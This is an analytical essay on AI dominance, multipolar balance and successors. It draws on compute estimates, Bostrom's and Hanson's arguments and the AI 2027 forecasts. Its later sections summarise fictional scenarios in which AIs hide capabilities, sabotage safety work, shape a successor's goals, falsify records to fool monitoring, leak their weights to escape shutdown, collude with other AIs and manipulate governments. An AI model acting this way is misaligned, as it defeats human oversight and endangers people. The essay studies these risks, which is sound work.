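# One Dominant AI or Many Weaker Ones: Could a Leading System Be Displaced, and Could It Permit a Successor?

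## What it means for one AI to dominate, and to permit a successor

A dominant AI is a system with far more computing power and ability than any other AI. For two decades, writers on advanced AI have disagreed about whether such a system would take control of the world, submit to checks from weaker systems, or let a more capable system take its place.

In an extreme case, one system runs on 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and a thousand others share the remaining 10 per cent equally, so each has 0.01 per cent. The leader has 9,000 times the computing power of any one of them, but only 9 times that of all of them combined. Which ratio matters more depends on whether the thousand can act together.

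Nothing close to the extreme case exists yet. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power, or compute, in "H100-equivalents", named after a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. A compute share is the fraction of the world total that a system or its owner can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, with OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent and the top five developers together probably under half. Among those five, the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) range from 1.74 million for OpenAI to 615,000 for SpaceXAI, a ratio of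 less than 3 to 1. Dividing the same world total as in the extreme case would give the leader 14.4 million and each of the others 1,600.

Shares of compute can change quickly, though. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two developers start with a combined 20 per cent of the world total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Within five years they have about 80 per cent.

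### What computing power buys

Developers use compute for training runs, the long calculations that produce a model. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers also use compute for the experiments that come before a run, and these took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

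Computing power also determines how many copies of a model can run. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running instance needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the 480,000 or so H100-equivalents then running OpenAI's models could do the work of 7 million people, on the tasks that AI could handle at the time. The estimate ranged from 400,000 to around 300 million, partly because nobody knows how many of a model's tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) match an hour of human thought. Scaling the central figure by chip count gives a rough sense of the extreme case. The leader would have some 210 million digital workers if all its chips ran copies, and each of the thousand weaker AIs would have about 23,000.

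Finally, more compute lets a model think for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models increasing token budgets and measured the length of the tasks they could finish, in hours a skilled human would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on narrow cybersecurity tasks, a twentyfold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, took the newest models from tasks of roughly 2 hours to tasks of 14 hours, at an 80 per cent success rate. An agent can use such a budget on one long attempt or many parallel ones, and a developer can also run a single copy faster by spreading it over more chips. The gains depend on feedback. More compute helps a good deal when an agent can run its code or test its exploit, but on a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

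### Why a share of the chips is not yet power

A large compute share does not guarantee a matching lead in ability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) describes a model in which the returns to raw compute shrink so much that even the companies that scale fastest could gain little or no advantage on prominent measures of capability.

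Dominance also depends on who can switch the machines off. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If a system had 90 per cent of the chips but rented all of them, the owners could still switch it off.

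Even a capable AI with secure hardware needs particular abilities to gain power over people and states. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls these "crucial capabilities" and names cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. How good an AI must be at any of them depends on how well the rest of the world defends itself. The value of a resource can also change suddenly. In a comment on Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent because something it holds, such as capacity for AI research, becomes the most valuable resource. He thought this was not too likely.

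The usual term for having enough power to dominate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". What is sufficient depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Sotala therefore adds a weaker *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, and which an AI could have without any prospect of ruling anything.

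A decisive advantage may belong to the state or company operating an AI rather than to the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first state or company with superintelligent AI to be able to neutralise its opponents easily, and expect the operators to keep the AI under control. The operators would then decide whether to show restraint towards rivals, unless they failed to control the AI, in which case the AI would decide.

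A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which its holder could take over, whereas in a *singleton* someone or something is already in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone adopted and that enforced itself. A singleton can contain many agents with conflicting aims, and an AI singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone.

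Polarity is a looser idea. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* describes a *multipolar* outcome as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world; several powerful AIs exist and none controls the rest. In a *unipolar* outcome, one very powerful AI shapes the future. The extreme case is unipolar in compute from the start, but whether it becomes a singleton depends on what the leader can do with its chips and what it chooses to do.

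### When a million copies are one system

In the extreme case, the leader is "one system", but it would run as a vast number of copies, each with its own task and memory. Anthropic's internal platform already had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once in 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). It is not obvious whether to count them as one agent or many.

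Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Models from other companies join in, and one of the AIs ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. Arbel and his co-authors define an agent as a stable unit with its own coherent set of goals, whatever models or instances make it up. They expect property to help separate AIs into such units, since AIs in charge of money and compute have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

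In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman counts agents in a similar way, assuming that those with the same utility function (the same ranking of possible outcomes) will coordinate well enough to be treated as a single agent. But copies with identical code can have different utility functions. Copies that all aim at one state of the world are natural allies, while copies that each aim to keep themselves running have conflicting goals, because each goal refers to a different copy.

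Instances of the same AI can also hold different beliefs. *Where is the Mind? (2026)* discusses whether to count minds by model, by instance or by persona, a recognisable character that a model can take on in many conversations. It favours a persona-based account but acknowledges that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs.

Experiments give some idea of whether copies of an AI would cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? (2026)* tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model was told how similar the other player was to it. Six of the nine defected every time at 0 per cent similarity and cooperated fully at 100 per cent. Cooperation based on similarity became very hard with more than two players, however,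 and a dominant system would have far more than two copies. The evidence for coordination is somewhat stronger when copies only need to match each other's choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture (2026)*, models that learned they were playing an identical copy reasoned much more often about which answer would stand out to both.

A reasonable rule is to count copies as one system when they pursue the same ends and would give each other resources to achieve them. Identical weights, the numbers that training produces, are not enough. Suppose the copies with 90 per cent of the compute split into ten rival blocs with 9 per cent each. Each bloc would still have 900 times the compute of any of the thousand weaker systems, but the world would be multipolar, even if all ten blocs ran the same model.

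### Two kinds of successor and two meanings of "could permit"

A dominant system might give way to its *own successor*, a more capable system that it builds or turns itself into. Developers already worry about recursive self-improvement, the process that would lead to such a successor. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid". An *outside successor* is a more capable system, made by others, that could replace the dominant one. *Displacement* happens when the dominant system loses its position to other systems against its will.

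The distinction between the two kinds of successor is less clear if we count AIs by their goals. If an AI builds a successor that keeps its goals, the successor is arguably the same agent, only stronger. If the successor's goals have shifted, the old system has little more reason to trust it than to trust a stranger's AI.

Saying that a dominant AI "could permit" a successor may mean that it could do so without losing what it values. Whether it could depends on what the successor would do with the position and whether any promise would bind it. Hoffman describes a possible bargain for an AI that surrenders instead of fighting. If the loser held 30 per cent of the pair's combined resources, the winner could change its own goals to spend up to 30 per cent on what the loser cared about. A dominant AI that stepped down on such terms would keep part of what it valued, if the terms held.

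The phrase may also mean that the AI would be willing. An AI might be willing to step aside but have no safe way to do it, or have a safe way and refuse. Hoffman's framework excludes both cases because it assumes that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. Bostrom's definition requires only the ability, so a singleton could allow an outside successor to rise, though it would stop being a singleton once it could no longer stop that successor.

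### Three reasons for restraint

A powerful system shows *restraint* when it does not use power over others, whether because it is unable to, because something deters it, or because it is unwilling. Commenters on Grace's post offered similar explanations for why the United States, the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, did not use them to take over the world. One thought it could have done so if it had acted without moral constraint. Another doubted that it had the means, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and a few ruined cities would not have crippled it. A third supposed that the attempt might have had a 50% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of ending in America's destruction, and that a cautious country would decline such a gamble.

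All three accounts fit what the United States did in those years, but they lead to different predictions. A system that holds back because it lacks the means, or because it is deterred by a threat, may act once that obstacle is gone. Only a system that is unwilling to act would keep leaving others alone without either obstacle, but only while its goals stayed the same.

### Where the positions divide

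Some expect the first AI that gets far enough ahead to take control and keep it, as happens in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story. Others expect many AIs to hold the strongest one in check. A third view is that a dominant AI could let other AIs gain power and perhaps even surpass it.

People disagree first about how far a leading AI would pull ahead before its rivals caught up, and whether it could disable them before they could defend themselves. If it could not, the weaker systems might be able to combine and displace it. It is also unclear whether a dominant AI would build a successor, since the successor's goals might differ from its own. If a powerful system left the others alone, someone would have to work out whether it chose to or had no alternative.

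## The case that the first AI far enough ahead takes control and keeps it

Those who expect the leading AI to take control usually argue in four steps. First, an AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement, so a small lead grows. Second, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Third, the AI uses that advantage to take control of the world, because control helps with almost any goal. Fourth, once in control, it stops anyone from building a rival. The conclusion requires all four steps, so it can be less likely than not even if each step is probable. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent.

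### From a lead to control

On this argument, the lead grows because AIs take over the work of improving AI. Amadori and colleagues describe the strongest version, in which AIs do all the research and the pace of progress depends on how good the best available AI is at it. The leader has the best AI, so it improves fastest and the gap can only widen. A shortage of chips might slow this down, but the AI could help design and make better chips.

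A weaker version of the argument requires only that followers stay the same number of months behind. As research accelerates, each month brings more progress, so the same delay becomes a larger gap in capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in progress. The Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent for his argument because it never concentrated power in a single nation, only in a few that kept each other in check.

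Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how research ability could turn into power. An AI that is good at AI design can use that skill to acquire others it lacks, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons research. Bostrom imagines that the AI would first hide how capable it has become while it gathers money and computing power, then act openly once it no longer needs secrecy. The AI could start without a body or an army, because it could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

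Readers of Grace's post on the book debated the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent. One reader pointed out that a few hundred men had defeated millions each time. Others replied that disease was a large part of the reason and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo thought the rebels strengthened the comparison, since an AI could also find allies. He thought its takeover might look like a world war in which it advised one side and somehow ended up in charge. Paul Christiano was more doubtful. He thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that states were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's. But he agreed that a very fast change in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

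Speed matters because rivals can catch up while the leader turns a discovery into a weapon. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives the example of nuclear fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered in 1938, more than six years before the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Rivals need only enough technology to resist, which is usually easier to get than enough to conquer. AI would probably shorten the time between discovery and weapon, though it could also speed up the rivals' defences.

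### Why an AI might act where people held back

An actor with the means to take over also needs a reason to do it. Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive strategic advantage: limited aims, decision rules that do not maximise anything, uncertainty, internal coordination problems, and the drawbacks of a takeover. He argues that these would restrain an AI less.

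An AI with limited aims, which values each extra unit of resources less than the last, is less willing to gamble on seizing control, but this protects others least when its advantage is decisive. Most people have limited aims in this sense and would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI might instead value every extra unit equally. If such an AI held 10 per cent of the world's resources and had a 20 per cent chance of seizing the rest, it would attack even if failure meant losing everything, because a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth more to it than a certain 10 per cent. An AI that valued resources by their square root would hold back, because it would value the gamble at 0.2 and its current share at about 0.32. At a 90 per cent chance of success, both would attack.

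An AI that already has 90 per cent of all resources has little to gain from attacking its rivals and a great deal to lose. If they would leave its share alone, even an AI that values every unit equally gains from an attack only when success is more than 90 per cent likely. Its main reason to attack would therefore be the fear that someone will take its share later. Wu adds that an AI with several goals may need many kinds of resource, and the best plan for achieving all its goals might not involve ruling the world.

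People also settle for results that are good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, but Bostrom points out that an AI might not do either. Developers try to train these limits into their models, so whether an AI has them depends on how well the training works.

Uncertainty deters some would-be revolutionaries, because revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised. A more capable AI could foresee more, but it would still have to predict other AIs, and Wu notes that the leading AI may not know that some of its competitors exist. Uncertainty can also encourage an attack, because a leading AI that cannot tell how strong a rival will be next year may prefer to act now.

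Bostrom's point about internal coordination is stronger. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 might go on to exclude the remaining 25, so every conspirator has reason to fear being one of the 25. An AI with a single set of goals doesn't have this problem. But even identical copies can have conflicting goals, so Wu goes too far in concluding that the parts of an AI would never betray the whole, on the grounds that their interests are identical.

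The United States could have exploited its atomic monopoly only by fighting a terrible war or threatening one. An AI with better technology might take over with less destruction, and it might not care about human deaths. But if it still depended on people for chips, electricity and repairs, it would harm itself by attacking them too early.

Bostrom's argument gives good reason not to assume that an AI would hold back just because the United States did. It is weaker as a prediction that an AI will attack, because training might give the AI limited aims or firm rules, and its copies might not agree.

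### Why control might last

Hoffman observes that the strong do not simply take everything from the weak today. Conquest consumes a lot of resources, and the most valuable resource to gain is often the other person, whose work loses much of its value if they are enslaved. These reasons may not protect a weak AI from a much stronger one, which could copy itself onto the weaker AI's hardware and use it just as well.

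In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a further reason for a superintelligence to take control. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could seriously compete with the first even if humans could not. Even an AI indifferent to people would therefore have a motive to stop them. It would not necessarily have to kill them, since controlling chip factories and data centres might be enough. Whether it would choose the milder method depends on the effort and risk each involves and on whether it places any value on human lives.

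Hoffman concludes that a world with many powers can turn into a singleton but never the reverse, so only the fastest route to a singleton matters. The claim that a singleton is permanent depends on his assumptions that any agent with consistent preferences will gather resources and reduce threats to its goals, and that the singleton is one agent whose goals stay the same. If its goals drifted, or parts of the system developed different goals, it could break up without any outside rival.

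*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, addresses that weakness. Human regimes end partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. An AI does not age, and digital storage can preserve a description of its goals exactly. The regime could keep many copies of the original system, compare them, and restore any that had changed. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks, a majority would be corrupted about once in 100,000 checks. With eleven copies, that would happen about once in 2 billion checks. Loyal AIs could also watch for people or machines that threatened the regime. Finnveden and his co-authors think that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

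The main objection is that such checks catch random errors but miss shared ones. If every copy misreads its goal in the same way when circumstances change, a vote among the copies will confirm the mistake. A system could avoid this by never changing, but then it would stop learning and might fall behind a secret rival. Once it had no rivals, it could stay the same without this risk, so exact copying is more useful for keeping control than for gaining it.

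Surveillance has a similar limit, because it is easiest while dangerous AI requires enormous data centres. If the first self-improving AI depended on only a few simple ideas, a small team or even one person might be able to build one. Wu takes this possibility from Bostrom. The regime would then have to watch far more people and machines.

### A worked forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known attempt to put dates and numbers on the argument. It draws on trends in computing power, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

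OpenBrain's other competitors start 3 to 9 months behind. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. By August the lag is down to two months. But OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research on algorithms 25-fold, while DeepCent's speed-up is tenfold. At that pace, OpenBrain makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so its lead in ability can grow even as its lead in time shrinks.

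In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, DeepCent has 10 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent. The White House considers seizing trailing companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent. OpenBrain's share never comes close to 90 per cent, and most of the danger comes from how quickly it improves its algorithms.

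By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. The company wants its next system, Agent-5, to follow the company's written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that they had been using part of their ability to sabotage that work. Staff circulate a warning and someone leaks it, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

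Agent-4 then has to align its successor, as its makers had to align it, but it does not fully understand its own goals, which are a mix of drives to do research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It leaves most of that unresolved and gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Even in this story, where an AI keeps control, the first successor does not receive an exact copy of its predecessor's goals.

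Agent-5 could attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it waits until a takeover is more likely to succeed, because people could probably still switch it off. A few years' delay is a tiny loss compared with a failure that could stop it for good.

The weaker Chinese system, DeepCent-2, also helps shape the outcome. In early 2028 it recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own government to build new weapons, and in 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. This successor combines the aims of the two AIs, though the governments believe it will serve both nations. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

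In this scenario, the AIs form a singleton by bargaining, without a fight, and the leader shares the result with a system whose maker had only half as much compute as OpenBrain in August 2027. This outcome differs from the simple version of the argument, in which the first AI to get ahead takes everything. It also undermines the hope that a second powerful AI would protect people from the first.

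The takeover also depends on what people do. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. The copies still have the same goals, but they can no longer coordinate their answers, and they tell contradictory lies when researchers question them separately. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

### What the forecasters have revised

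The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they delayed their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. By the start of 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

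The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

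Some of the changes weaken the case for a runaway leader. The August model allows for the time it takes to train an AI after someone finds a better method, which makes the fastest accelerations less likely. In the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which has not happened. The forecasters still thought the assumed Chinese lag of about six months was roughly right, though it was closer to four months by one capability index.

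AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes the most important revision, which is to give the single leader close rivals. Several American companies were competing closely by early 2026, and in the scenario two of them trail OpenBrain by only one month. The two companies merge. Their AI and OpenBrain's Agent-4 test each other, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sell most of its compute to the merged company. Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting China steal a copy of it. That copy allies itself with the leading Chinese model, escapes, and offers its services to other governments. In the scenario, the most capable AI can no longer wait because its rivals are only a month behind, and it loses its position at home and has to look for protection abroad.

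In a July essay by six authors, the group also proposed avoiding the race by delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### The same reasoning applied to states

In the dominance doctrine, a state or company takes control instead of the AI, and the doctrine assumes that it can control the AI it builds. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage. If AI improves quickly enough, he thinks, a lead of a few months could be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The idea has influenced American policy debates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced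 AI first.

Amadori and colleagues list the technologies that could make such a lead decisive. Missile defences might undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks might disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Drone swarms and automated factories would add to the advantage. The leader could then use threats or force to stop every other AI programme, making its position permanent. Aschenbrenner hopes instead that once the United States is clearly going to win, it will offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on their own AI.

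*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that this reasoning can leave a premise unstated, that such a technology is possible at all against a modern superpower. A state in charge would also face the restraints that Bostrom thought an AI might lack. Governments contain people who disagree, and most leaders would not risk nuclear war for a chance of ruling the world. In *AI 2027* the White House asks for plans to bomb Chinese data centres, but two months later officials still regard an attack as extreme and unlikely. The doctrine therefore explains how a state could gain a decisive advantage better than it explains why the state would use it.

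A state that won might not keep control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overrides the elected government and the army. An engineer or a foreign hacker could make one possible by hiding a backdoor in the model. The danger is especially serious for democracies, because a group with a superintelligent AI would no longer need the consent of voters, courts or soldiers.

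## The case that many AIs keep the strongest one in check

The argument that one AI could take over depends on the leader getting far ahead of everyone else. Critics think useful ideas spread too fast for that, and that if a leader did get far ahead, everyone behind it would ally against it. The weaker AIs need not be benevolent for this to work, as long as each prefers a world in which nobody dominates.

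### Shared progress

Yudkowsky and Hanson (2008) argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether one AI could outgrow all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single AI could go within weeks from too weak to notice to strong enough to take over the world, mostly by improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson thought the AI industry might grow very fast, but that its members would grow together.

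Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its few most basic design choices) from its content (its many smaller features and its knowledge). New technologies usually begin with incompatible designs and then settle on common standards, which let developers borrow each other's improvements. If AI gets better mainly by accumulating content, a project working alone has to match the combined output of everyone who shares. Leaks further narrow any lead it has. Yudkowsky objected that AIs of different designs could not trade knowledge so easily, because two AIs that had each learned what an apple is would store the concept in forms that the other could not read.

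Hanson thought one project could pull far ahead of the others only if architecture mattered enormously. If a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its effectiveness and so helping it find the next, its ability would grow about a millionfold. Hanson did not think even that would be nearly enough, and he saw no sign of such a run of insights in the AI research he knew.

Later developments have counted against parts of both positions. Hanson called it pure fantasy that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and large language models have come much closer to this than he expected. But most of their data is human writing, so they did draw on the store of human knowledge that he said an AI would need. Competing companies also train similar designs on similar text, which helps explain why several of them were so close in capability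 in early 2026.

Yudkowsky also replied that even if no AI outpaces the others, AIs as a group could outpace humans and then agree to exclude them. This argument doesn't depend on the AIs' architecture. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not endanger those institutions by exterminating people. His answer depends on AIs continuing to use human institutions even when they could build their own.

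Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether advanced AI had to take the form of a single agent. He described many AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation system, for example, could have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology and still only translate text. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate it piece by piece. Advances in AI would then speed up further advances across the industry, without any one system rewriting itself. By the time somebody built a self-improving agent with goals of its own, equally capable services would already be widespread, and some would be working on defence. Drexler expected collusion among such systems to be fragile and easy to disrupt.

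Drexler's model doesn't specify who would own the services. He accepted that accelerating progress could heavily concentrate capabilities, and a company with most of the world's chips could run most of the services itself. He also accepted that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Why a lead might stay small

The advantage of a head start depends on how fast the leader improves. If capability doubles every three months, a company one month behind has 79 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every week, the same company has only 5 per cent. The leader can therefore pull far ahead only if its doubling time is much shorter than its lead.

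Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and at the start of 2026 training a new one commonly took three to six months. At that pace, a three-month head start lets the leader train at most one extra generation. Chip factories and power stations take even longer to build. Early writers found much faster progress easy to believe in because they imagined minds that ran at the speed of computer chips, with billions of steps a second, and improved themselves in hours.

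A lead can also shrink in relative terms. If an AI improves at a rate proportional to its capability, growth is exponential, and a follower on the same path always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If the rate is proportional only to the square root of capability, capability grows with the square of time. A leader with a six-month head start would then be four times as capable as its follower one year after the leader started, but only 23 per cent more capable after five years.

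There is some evidence that AI progress has diminishing returns. Each further fixed cut in a model's prediction errors requires multiplying the training resources. Algorithms also seem to have improved by a fairly steady percentage each year while the field was growing rapidly, which suggests that steady progress needs ever more effort. But all this evidence comes from research led by people. A future AI might learn new skills as it works, without anyone having to train a successor, or it might improve the software around the model, which takes far less time than retraining. Diminishing returns also wouldn't keep the leader in check if its growth levelled off far above everyone else. The evidence is weak and circumstantial, as people who make the case for many AIs tend to acknowledge.

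An AI that pulls ahead must use its lead before rivals catch up. Political influence takes years to build, and earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably take longer than a few months. A cyberattack looks like the quickest option. An AI inside a rival's network could delete the rival's models or plant small, hard-to-trace errors that spoil the next training run. So whether rivals can catch up depends a good deal on their computer security.

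### Coalitions against the front-runner

Even without a sudden takeover, a leading AI might win slowly, because size helps it grow. Players of empire-building games call this snowballing. More land supports more cities and soldiers, and the soldiers then win more land. Real empires and companies eventually run into trouble because their officials and staff pursue their own interests. An AI whose copies shared the same goals and exchanged information at computer speed might keep growing for much longer.

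In games between human players, a leader's advantage often stops growing because the other players anticipate the threat and ally against the leader. Suppose the leader has 30 per cent of all power and five rivals have 14 per cent each. The leader can beat any one of them, but three together have 42 per cent. After many rounds of diplomacy, such games tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. AIs might do better, since they may want different things and could divide resources in proportion to their strength instead of fighting over them.

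The comparison makes the coalition look stronger than it should. Players can talk instantly and mostly care only about winning, while real states have often failed to unite against a conqueror. A coalition also has to form early. In the extreme case, all thousand rivals together have only a ninth of the leader's compute. Unless tests show that weaker AIs can win at such a disadvantage, the coalition argument applies to close races and gives little reason to think that rivals could check a leader that is already far ahead.

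The leading AI might also come to dominate just by stopping its rivals from launching spacecraft. Distant regions are probably easy to defend once settled, so it could end up with nearly everything without defeating those rivals on Earth.

Strong network defences and wide access to capable AI make it harder for a hostile AI to seize control, but they also make it harder for a well-meaning AI to remove hostile rivals. Anyone who supports these measures should expect to live alongside several powerful AIs, some of them possibly hostile. A company that cannot win the race to build the strongest AI may still do some good by staying close behind, because a smaller gap gives the winner less time to take over. However, a close race also leaves every company less time for safety work.

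### A scenario with three close rivals

The AI Futures Project's competition scenario follows such a balance to its end, with two American companies a month behind OpenBrain. Because it is fiction, its author decided what each AI would do, but writing it required him to work out at every step who could stop whom.

In this scenario, competition helps at first. NeuroMorph, one of the two trailing companies, sells a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The scandal alarms the public and the government, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with OpenBrain's 3 per cent. The other trailing company, Elaris Labs, draws on NeuroMorph's research to produce Elara-3, which really is aligned with its makers. The scenario's argument is that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one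 succeeds at alignment, and also more likely that at least one fails.

Mutual checking works less well. When Elara-3 and OpenBrain's Agent-4 examine each other, Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, so the President orders its shutdown.

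By then Agent-4 has an ally in Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is weaker and has hidden goals of its own. Each AI expects to end up powerless against the United States if it acts alone. Since neither trusts the other, they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that neither can do without the other. Agent-4 contributes better algorithms, and within weeks Deep-1, now called Deep-2, is almost as capable. The coalition that forms in this story includes the former front-runner, and it works against people and the one AI on their side.

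On 5 November 2027 Agent-4 leaks its weights across the internet, so that any government with enough chips can run it. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and claims that the Americans shut it down for refusing to help them dominate. The US government offers to share 15 per cent of its AI compute with governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 also helps criminal gangs, because a government that faces more crime will give more power to an AI that can fight crime. Many governments let it control the targeting of drones and missiles.

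Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent, and they expect to lose their edge as the United States uses its much greater compute to improve Elara-3. They try to provoke a war instead. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if American AI development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but does not escalate further. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal.

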